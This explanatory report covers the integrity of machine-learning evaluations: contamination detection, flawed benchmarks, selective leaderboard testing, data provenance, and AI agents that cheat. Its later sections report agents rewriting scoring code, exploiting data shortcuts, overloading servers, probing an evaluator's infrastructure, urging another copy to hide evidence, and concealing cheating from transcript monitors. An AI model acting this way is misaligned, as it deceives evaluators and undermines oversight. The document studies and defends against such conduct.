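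Their alternative first finds the training passages most similar in meaning to each test question, then asks a strong language model whether any of them is a reworded version. It scored at least 0.94 for every subject and language, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It found matches for 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems in a sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, and for 21 in CodeAlpaca, a data set that an OpenAI model generated. One of the CodeAlpaca matches was a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Many programmers write this exercise without seeing HumanEval, so such a match isn't evidence of copying, although training on it could still raise the score.

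A developer could use the rewriting method to cheat. Training directly on the test questions gave models a suspicious 100% on HumanEval and GSM-8K, but a cheat could aim for a much lower score. If a model gets 70% of questions right, teaching it the answers to a random tenth of the test raises its score to only 73%. As with the duplicated X-rays, the score would not show whether anyone had cheated, because synthetic training data that happened to contain paraphrased test questions could add the same three points.

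### SWE-bench Verified: exposed solutions and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. Its changes must pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 by having experts filter an older one. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, the company investigated whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) found faulty tests, which lower scores, and exposure to the solutions, which raises them.

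Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the description, such as a function called `get_annotation`. Others checked for fixes to additional bugs.

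The 138 problems were not a random sample, so their 59.4% fault rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and some of the 362 unexamined ones may also be faulty. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only 2.7 more points.

One sign of exposure is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a parameter with that name around version 4.1. The faulty test in effect measured whether the model could recall the original solution.

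OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for 15 turns on each problem to try to draw out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. Because GPT-5 could see the correct fix, another model checked that its questions had not given too much away. The three models may have learned the fixes from the projects' public code rather than from a copy of the benchmark, but this would help them just as much.

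OpenAI gave examples of exposure but no overall rate, and it did not calculate how much exposure had raised any model's score. Its statement that improvements "increasingly reflect" exposure therefore goes further than the evidence it published. The case for abandoning the benchmark is stronger, because a score affected by both remembered fixes and wrongly rejected solutions is hard to interpret, whatever the proportions. The research institute Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in its benchmark database.

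In February, OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's investigation had found fewer and milder signs of exposure in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Detecting contamination without the training data

Outside evaluators usually cannot search a company's training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model. They can give it half of a test question and ask for the rest, but a model may complete a common question without having seen the test, and a model trained on paraphrases of the test may fail to reproduce the original wording. According to *DyePack* (2025), most methods that work without the training data offer no formal guarantee about false alarms.

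Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used the order of a benchmark's questions to test for contamination with a guaranteed limit on false positives. If the order in the published file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that trained on the file may do so. An evaluator can compare the model's probability for the published order with its probabilities for 999 random shuffles. If the published order has the highest probability, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, meaning that an uncontaminated model would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing this result. The paper also presents a more efficient version that splits the benchmark into parts and combines the results.

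One study tested four public language models and found little evidence of widespread, strong contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks, with a threshold of 0.001, and reported contamination in every open model it examined except the basic version of Google's Gemma. The instruction-trained version failed the test, which suggests that it was exposed to the benchmark data during its later training.

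Another possible explanation is that the published order was not arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the benchmarks in that study, has several questions about each passage. If the researchers shuffled the questions individually, even an uncontaminated model might assign a higher probability to the original order because it keeps related questions together. The basic Gemma model's clean result counts against this explanation, since the grouping should have affected that model too.

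Evaluators can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. This requires access only to the model's answers, but small effects are hard to detect. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on both 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so it has to exceed about 3.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If a tenth of the old questions had leaked and the model got all of those right, its score on the old questions would rise by two points, and the comparison would miss this about four times in five.

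The new questions might also be harder, as the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images apparently were. Evaluators can check by testing models that finished training before the original benchmark came out. If those models' scores drop just as much on the new questions, contamination is unlikely to be the reason.

A benchmark's publisher can make training on leaked questions easier to detect by watermarking their wording before release. The publisher uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and a language model rewrites the questions with a slight preference for words from one half. A model trained on these questions may pick up the same preference. Suppose an evaluator checks 10,000 of its word predictions on the benchmark and finds 5,250 from the favoured half. Without exposure, the expected number is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so a count at least this high would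 occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. This assumes that the predictions are independent, which requires the evaluator to count repeated phrases only once.

*DyePack* plants backdoors in the benchmark itself. The publisher adds questions that contain trigger phrases and gives each trigger a planted answer. Suppose there are eight triggers and ten possible answers, and the publisher has drawn each planted answer at random. A model that has never seen the benchmark has a one-in-ten chance of matching each one. The chance that it matches at least seven of the eight is

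8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073,

or about one in 1.4 million. The publisher leaves the planted questions out of the model's actual score.

All these error rates measure how often a test wrongly flags a model as contaminated, not how often it misses a contaminated one. The miss rate depends on how much of the benchmark the model saw, how many times, and in what form.

| Method | Access needed | What a negative result does not rule out |
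|---|---|---|
| Search for shared words | All the training data | Paraphrases and translations |
| Search by meaning, then a language model's judgement | All the training data | Matches that the search or the judging model missed |
| Preference for the published order | The model's probabilities for long texts | Questions seen singly, in another order or too rarely |
| Newly written questions | The model's answers | Small gains, or leaked material that helps with old and new questions alike |
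| Watermarked wording | The secret key and the model's word predictions | Exposure to reworded questions or to copies made before watermarking |
| Planted answers | The model's answers to triggered questions | Training on a copy without the planted questions |

### The best of 27 equally good models

A developer can inflate a score without any leak by measuring several models and publishing one result. Suppose a company has 27 variants of a model, all equally good, and each measured score equals the true score plus independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. If Φ(x) is the probability that one variant's noise is below x standard deviations, the probability that all 27 are below x is Φ(x)²⁷. The median of the highest score is therefore where

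Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/27) = 0.975,

which gives x = 1.95. The average is slightly higher because the highest score is occasionally very high. With φ for the bell curve's density, it is

∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0.

The company can thus expect its best score to be about 2σ above the variants' common average. Readers who know that it tested 27 variants can allow for this. If the company reveals only the winner, the score looks like an ordinary measurement, and the published margin of error will be too narrow.

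### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings, and a 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that the operators let some companies test several unreleased models privately and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested at least 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

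Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which had models on the same leaderboard. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points from luck on average.

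Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest-rated one brings some real improvement. In another trial, two different versions of a larger Cohere model received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059. If the variants' true ratings also had a standard deviation of 11, the best of 27 would have a measured rating about 31 points above average, half of it real and half due to luck. New votes after release would remove the half due to luck, but the company would keep the real improvement, an advantage over competitors who had to choose their model without Arena votes.

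Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of private testing, but they report the result inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They did not have the ratings of Meta's private variants, so the actual gain from choosing among them is unknown.

Companies with more models in the Arena also receive more of its users' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and raised the share that came from the Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The training questions need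 not be the test questions, so this is not necessarily contamination, but a higher Arena rating may reflect training on Arena users' questions and tastes more than general ability.

The operators replied that they invite all providers to submit models, and that it is fair for some to choose to test more than others. That answers the complaint about unequal access only if every provider knew about private testing, and Singh and colleagues say they learned of it only after asking the operators about a different problem. Equal access also would not remove the bias from publishing only the best result. If every company tested 27 variants, all their initial ratings would be too high, and newcomers with one model would still be at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every variant's rating and limit each provider to testing perhaps three at a time. With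 three equally good variants instead of 27, the expected gain from luck falls from 2.0 standard deviations to 0.85, or about nine points.

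## What happens when an AI agent can reach its own evaluation?

An AI agent that runs machine-learning experiments can raise its score by building a better model or by overfitting through reuse of validation scores it is allowed to see. If its permissions allow, it can also open the held-out data or rewrite the code that computes the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Evaluator tampering is reward hacking that changes the scoring code, its files or its environment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also includes subtler kinds, such as skipping a verification step and inferring the answer from information stored near the task.

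Suppose the hospital group asks an agent to improve an X-ray classifier that is 88% accurate. The developers keep their own copy of the scoring program and use it to check the agent's result.

| What the agent does | Score it reports | Score from the trusted copy | Accuracy on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the classifier | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Trains on the test images | 99% | 99% | 88% |
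| Changes the scoring code | 99% | 88% | 88% |

The trusted copy reveals the altered scoring code but not the training on test images, because a classifier trained on those images does label them correctly. Unlike contamination from web pages, however, this leak happens during the project, so the developers can log or block it.

### Two locks for two routes

A benchmark published in March 2026 tested both kinds of protection on agents built from two small open models, TinyLlama (about one billion parameters) and a version of Qwen (seven billion). The agents worked on three tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying CIFAR-10 images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Every run started in a fresh project folder. The benchmark software logged the agent's changes to the code and the files the training program opened. It also checked the scoring code's fingerprint against the original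 and recalculated the score with a trusted copy of that code.

The researchers counted a run as compromised only if they had direct evidence, either a changed fingerprint or a logged read of a forbidden file. A difference between the reported and recalculated scores was not enough. Such a difference appeared in 11 of 240 unrestricted runs of a control agent that changed nothing, so treating every mismatch as tampering would have produced false positives.

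They then tested four sets of permissions with a scripted attacker that tried both routes in every run. The results were the same for both models, with 120 runs per model in each row.

| Restriction | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test files closed during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Locking the scorer means that the software computes the official score with clean code outside the agent's folder, so the agent can edit its own copy without affecting that score. The percentages confirm that each lock worked as intended and that neither could replace the other. They do not estimate how often real attacks succeed, because the script tries the same thing every time. Even together, the locks would not stop an agent from poisoning the training data.

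With the control agent, the two locks together added about 2% to the median running time. With agents trying to improve the model, locking the scorer added 25% to 31%. The researchers attribute the difference to these agents' many rounds of evaluation, each with extra checks.

### Why exactly half?

The benchmark also included two types of agent that were told only to improve the score. They tried to alter the evaluation code in half their runs, a result Prasad and colleagues also cite. The attempts always succeeded when the scorer was unlocked and never when it was locked. The software logged no attempts to read test data during training.

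A rate of exactly one half for both models is odd. Each model had 240 of these runs under each set of permissions, and even if every run were a fair coin toss, exactly 120 attempts would occur only about 5% of the time. Unless the figures are heavily rounded, it is more likely that one type of agent edited the evaluation code in every run and the other type never did. The tasks cannot explain the split, since there were three of them with equal numbers of runs. Separate rates for the two agents would show whether the type of agent explains it. If so, the 50% comes from the researchers' decision to test one agent of each type, and adding a third that left the code alone would have lowered it to 33%.

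The definition of an attempt was also broad, covering any proposed or actual change to the evaluation program, even to fix a bug. But reported results in the unlocked runs were often well above the recalculated ones, which shows that some of the edits did inflate scores. No leakage attempts were logged, but the log could miss files opened by a separate program that the agent had started.

Stronger models have edited test files much less often in a different setting. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched its records of agents working on SWE-bench Verified and found that OpenAI's o4-mini had edited test files on 8 of 498 problems. Four other models had each done so on one or two. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. These agents had to fix a bug rather than maximize a score,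 so the lower rate may not be due to model strength.

### Optional shortcuts in the data

An agent can inflate its score without tampering with the scorer if the data contain a shortcut. BaitBench, the benchmark by Prasad and colleagues that includes the overlapping-source task from the previous section, has two more tasks of this kind. In one, every public test record has four near-copies in the training data with an identical target. Each target includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, so a model that predicts only from the general pattern has a typical error of about 0.8. Copying the target from the nearest training record cuts the error on the public test to zero but fails on a hidden test set without duplicates. In the other task, the labels are random, so no method can be expected to get more than 50% of new cases right.

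Seven agents each made about 180 runs. The agents could see the public test labels but were told to use them only through a fixed scoring program. In half the runs, the instructions added a validity rule that an improvement would not count if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplicates, overlapping sources or a similar shortcut. Two language models then judged whether each run's final solution involved reward hacking.

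| Agent | Without the validity rule | With the validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Average | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall rate was 57.1%. It was 72.5% for near-duplicates, somewhat higher for overlapping sources, and 16.3% for coin flips. More than half of the validity rule's small average effect came from GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate was low partly because over half of its runs recorded no experiments. In the rest, the rate was 46.8%.

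Prasad and colleagues checked several other explanations. The agents had run in different coding programs, so the researchers reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a shared one. One model's reward-hacking rate rose by 4.7 points and the other's fell by 4.2, and each change could have been due to chance. The two original judges came from the same model families as some of the agents, but a judge from an unrelated family flagged about as many runs (59.5%). In a smaller test, agents had to label each of their own experiments as valid, invalid or unsure. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, 56.3% still involved reward hacking, compared with 55.6% without the labels.

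How much of this deserves to be called cheating depends on the judges' instructions, which required them to count a solution as reward hacking if it showed the expected gap between public and hidden scores, even if its code was clean. But using knowledge of a source is ordinary practice when the same source will appear again. A hospital that expects to see the same patients next year, for example, has good reason to use their past records. The basic instructions did not tell the agents that the hidden data would come from new sources. The 54.0% is therefore better evidence of misconduct than the higher figure without the rule, because the rule explicitly named overlap and duplicates.

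Even under the rule, a standard method that predicts from similar records could exploit duplicates without the agent noticing. To find out what the agents knew, Prasad and colleagues had another language model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges flagged. In 59.3% of these runs, the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid, but submitted the solution anyway. In most of the others, it wrote only about overfitting in general or showed no awareness of a problem.

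The coin-flip task is the hardest to interpret. Its smallest version has 20 public test records, so a useless model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. An agent that tried 20 unrelated models and kept the best would expect a public score of about 71% without reading a label or breaking a rule. The two judges had to decide when such a gap was too large to have arisen without cheating. One flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other flagged 21.0%.

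Instructions seemed to matter more in an earlier trial by the same researchers, in which agents adapted a small language model to do well on a programming benchmark. Agents cheated in none of the four runs under the original rules, but in four of five runs after the researchers removed four rules that forbade particular cheats, such as training on the test data. The runs had different time limits and were too few to explain why a rule had so little effect in BaitBench.

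### What government evaluators found

The shortcuts in BaitBench were planted, but evaluators also find unplanned ones in their own tests. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported the results of CAISI's search for such shortcuts. They distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which an agent's solution satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

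| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | Disabled checks or fitted code to the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (known security flaws) | Overloaded the server instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

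These are minimum rates, since the search may have missed cases. The cases were also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, in 1% of its attempts. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so the rate there probably depends as much on the flaws in those tasks as on the models. An audit by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also found that agents could score highly on well-known benchmarks without doing the tasks.

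The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found higher rates in July 2026, but it counted attempts as well as successes. In its cybersecurity tests, an agent must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system while staying within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models it analysed tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could explain the differences between models from the same company, but probably not the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

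AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. But CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The results may differ because a capable model can often solve an ordinary task honestly but can only score on an impossible one by cheating.

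AISI's most serious case also involved an impossible task, which staff had misconfigured. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure and set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leaked information but says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

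AISI and CAISI also define cheating differently. AISI defines it as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, even if the agent obeyed every instruction. This avoids having to guess what the model understood. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the agents' instructions did not forbid looking up Cybench answers or require using the specified flaw on CVE-Bench.

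### Reading the transcripts

Both institutes look for cheating in transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did. CAISI had too many to read by hand, and its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that gives each transcript to three language models. The models also receive the intended solution, whether the agent succeeded, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. Each model rates its confidence in any cheating it finds from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

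People then checked every apparent success, because when cheating is this rare, even accurate reviewers can flag more false cases than real ones. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, to avoid missing whole types of cheating, and then used the false alarms to refine its rules. The reviewers had often mistaken legitimate solutions to security puzzles for cheating, but became much more reliable once CAISI showed them the intended solution.

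AISI uses a language model to label both individual actions and whole runs. It estimated how many cases of cheating this monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had found. For its published capability results, AISI also has people review transcripts, and it says that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. AISI accepts that this assurance is only as reliable as the review.

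Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The models in AISI's tests did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it varies how much reasoning it writes from case to case. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

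*EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared transcript review with other ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, such as answers written directly into the code, and extra hidden tests added very little. Hidden data may matter more when the cheating is less obvious. The judges in BaitBench saw each solution's score on the hidden set, and in the coin-flip task the code alone never gave them enough evidence to agree on a case of reward hacking.

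### How cheating changed a capability estimate

Reviewers who find cheating must still decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

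| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change the measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If the evaluator counts the four as failures, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the evaluator counts them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the evaluator excludes them, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

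None of these rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for finding a loophole. Leaving the attempts out biases the result if models cheat more on tasks they find hard, because the remaining tasks are then easier than the original set. It also removes data. METR had no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

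METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The review was not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's tendency to cheat can depend on the task and, as METR points out, on the wording of its instructions. Evaluators therefore cannot measure the tendency once and correct every later score by the same amount.

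METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring would probably also have caught something worse. That inference is weaker for behaviour a model tries to hide, and in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR warns that if future models seem to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that an outside evaluator could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

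## How do practitioners protect and check the whole process?

Practitioners add checks at each stage, from the arrival of the data to the final test, because locking the scoring code does not help if someone has already altered the validation images. Many of these checks depend on earlier ones. For example, a locked test set gives a misleading score if the training set contains copies of the test images.

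### Recording where the data came from

Suppose the hospital group collects its 70,000 X-rays from several hospitals. A provenance record lists which hospital supplied each image, when it arrived, who labelled it and any later changes. If one supplier is found to be compromised, the developers can find and remove everything it sent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, also describes poison forensics, which traces a deployed model's misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Investigators can then use the provenance record to identify which supplier sent those examples.

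To detect later changes, developers use a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing one pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developers list each image's hash with its label and the set it belongs to, because an attacker could relabel an image or move it to another set without changing its hash. They then digitally sign the list. The hashes for 70,000 images take up only about 2 megabytes. Checking the images against the signed list would reveal the earlier attack in which someone swapped 51 genuine X-rays for copies of others.

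A valid signature shows that the list has not changed since someone with the secret key signed it, but not that the images were clean at the time. Images poisoned before signing will pass every later check, so Vassilev and colleagues are right to suggest attesting to a dataset's integrity after cleaning it. A hash published next to the file also offers little protection against the dataset's host, who can replace both. Developers can instead keep the hash from their first download and compare it with other users' copies.

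### Auditing the labels and the splits

In a label audit, radiologists reread a random sample of images without seeing the existing labels. The necessary sample size depends on how many labels or images an attacker changed. In the earlier example of two competing classifiers, the attacker had to alter 589 of the 10,000 validation images, or only 56 if each one had an extreme effect on the loss. A random sample of about 50 images has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 589, but the same chance of including one of the 56 requires a sample of about 520. Even when the sample includes an altered image, the radiologists would probably miss the attack if the pixel changes were tiny and the label was correct.

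Developers can find ordinary labelling mistakes faster by first checking the images for which a cross-validated model most confidently predicts a different label. This works less well against a backdoor because the training folds also contain poisoned images, so the model learns to predict the attacker's labels.

Once the data are clean, the developers have to decide how to split them. If every patient has four X-rays and the developers assign images to sets at random, five-sevenths of the images go to training. The chance that a test image has at least one companion from the same patient in the training set is

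1 − (2/7)³ = 0.98.

Assigning all of a patient's images to the same set prevents this. Holding out whole hospitals tests whether the classifier works at a new site, and holding out the most recent year tests whether it works on later patients. The best choice depends on where and when the hospital group plans to use the classifier. If it holds out only one hospital, even thousands of images from there are weak evidence of how well the classifier will work at another.

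A split by patient relies on accurate patient records. Near-duplicate searches compare the images themselves, so they can find copies filed under two spellings of a name. SHA-256 hashes match only when files are identical, so they miss an image that has been resaved in another format. A perceptual hash shrinks the image to a small grid and records which cells are brighter than their neighbours, so a resaved copy gives nearly the same result. Comparing 50,000 training images with 10,000 test images involves 500 million pairs, so a false-match rate of one in a million would leave people 500 false matches to check. The search can also miss two X-rays that one patient had a year apart, since they may look no more alike than those of two different patients.

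Developers can also train a classifier to tell the training and validation sets apart. They mix equal numbers of images from each, label each image with the set it came from, train the classifier on part of the mixture and test it on the rest. If the sets are alike, the accuracy should be close to 50%. With 2,000 test images, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so 54% would be strong evidence of a difference.

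This check could reveal a batch of artificial images or a new scanner that supplied only the validation set. It is less sensitive when an attacker has altered only a few images. Suppose 6% of the validation images are altered and the classifier recognises every one, but the rest look just like training images. Its best strategy is to call all the rest training images, which gives an expected accuracy of only 53%. Inspecting the images it most confidently assigns to the validation set would reveal more than its average accuracy does. The check misses altered labels if the classifier is given only the images, and it misses poison that is equally common in both sets. Developers who split the data by date or hospital should expect the classifier to find a difference.

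### Tuning without using the final test

Developers with little data can use nested cross-validation to separate tuning from evaluation. They divide the data into, say, five outer folds and set one aside. They run ordinary cross-validation on the other four to choose the hyperparameters, retrain on all four with the best setting, and score the model on the fold they set aside. They repeat this for each outer fold and average the five scores.

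Suppose the developers have 200 X-rays labeled by coin flip and use cross-validation to compare twenty settings whose mistakes are unrelated. Each setting's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best will score around 57% by chance. Nested cross-validation computes the score from images that played no part in choosing the setting, so that score should average 50%.

With twenty settings and five inner folds, nested cross-validation takes 505 training runs instead of 101. The result estimates how well the whole tuning procedure works, since each outer fold may lead to a different setting. Within each training portion, the developers must also separately repeat steps such as filling in missing ages or choosing blood tests, or information will leak between the folds. Nested cross-validation does not remove poison that is present in every fold. It also does not prevent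 bias if the developers see a disappointing result, redesign the procedure and run it again.

A project with more data can give the test set to a custodian, preferably someone with no stake in the result. The developers send the finished model, and the custodian runs it on a machine without internet access and returns one score. A log records each run, the model's hash and the person who requested the run. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, deleting an entry breaks the chain unless someone also rewrites all the later entries. The custodian should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere to detect such a rewrite. The log reveals repeated use of the test set, but not copies made before the custodian received it.

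Before the final test, the developers should write down the measure they will use, the score they require and what they will do if the model fails. Suppose the hospital requires 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images. A model whose true accuracy is 89.7% has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the developers replace each failed model with another that is no better, and the models' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of five passes is 59%. After a failure, they need either new test data or a stricter threshold that accounts for the earlier attempts. Competition hosts who must return many scores can keep part of the test data private or use a restricted leaderboard such as the Ladder.

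### Investigating a two-point gap

Say a classifier gets 92% of 5,000 validation images right, but only 90% of 2,000 images that the hospital collected independently. The variance of each accuracy is p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 5,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 2,000) = 0.0077,

or 0.77 percentage points. Dividing the gap of 2 points by 0.77 gives z = 2.6. If the classifier were equally accurate on both kinds of image, and nobody had used the validation score to choose it, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time.

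But the developers used the validation score. If they picked the best of twenty equally good classifiers whose mistakes were unrelated, its validation score would be about 0.7 points too high on average. Selection could explain about a third of the gap, or more if they had tried many more versions or used each score to design the next one. The new images might also be harder, perhaps because they come from older scanners or because different radiologists labelled the borderline cases. Or someone might have altered the validation images or the scoring code. Because z is 2.6 whichever explanation is right, the developers need other checks to distinguish between them.

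Practitioners can first recalculate the validation score with a trusted copy of the code and the signed files, then collect new images from the same hospitals and period as the validation set.

| Cause of the gap | Recalculated validation score | Score on new images from the original sources |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | 92% | About 90% |
| Changed data | 92% | About 92% |
| Tampering with the code, or with files after signing | Usually below 92% | About 90% |
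| Tampering with files before signing | 92% | About 90% |

Selection bias and early tampering give the same results in this table. To tell them apart, the developers can score the rejected classifiers on the new images. If the twenty classifiers were equally good, the rejected ones should do about as well as they did in validation. If an attacker altered the validation set to make one classifier win, some of the rejected ones may do much better on the new images. Leakage can also produce a 92% score that falls to 90% on new images, so the developers should search for duplicates too.

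The alarm misses smaller problems. With the same numbers of images, a gap of 1 point gives z = 1.3, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 1-point difference, the developers would need about 13,000 images in each set. Even then, a small gap would not rule out altered validation data, as the earlier example of models A and B showed.

### Proving a score to outsiders

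These checks help developers who control the process. A customer who receives only a score has to trust that the company ran the test and is selling the model it tested. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) replaced some of this trust with cryptography in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly and can keep some of the inputs secret.

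The company converts its model into a circuit, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. It then runs the model on the test data and creates a proof for each output. The proof shows, without revealing the parameters, that a model whose parameters have a particular hash produces that output from that input. Anyone with the outputs and the correct labels can check the proofs and calculate the score. If the company wants to hide the individual outputs, it can create another proof that covers only the final score.

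A customer can later challenge the company to prove that a particular answer came from the model with the same hash, but each challenge covers only one answer. If 1% of a service's answers were ones that the tested model would not have given, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these.

Checking the proofs is cheap, but making them is not. These are the costs for one output:

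| Model | Parameters | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
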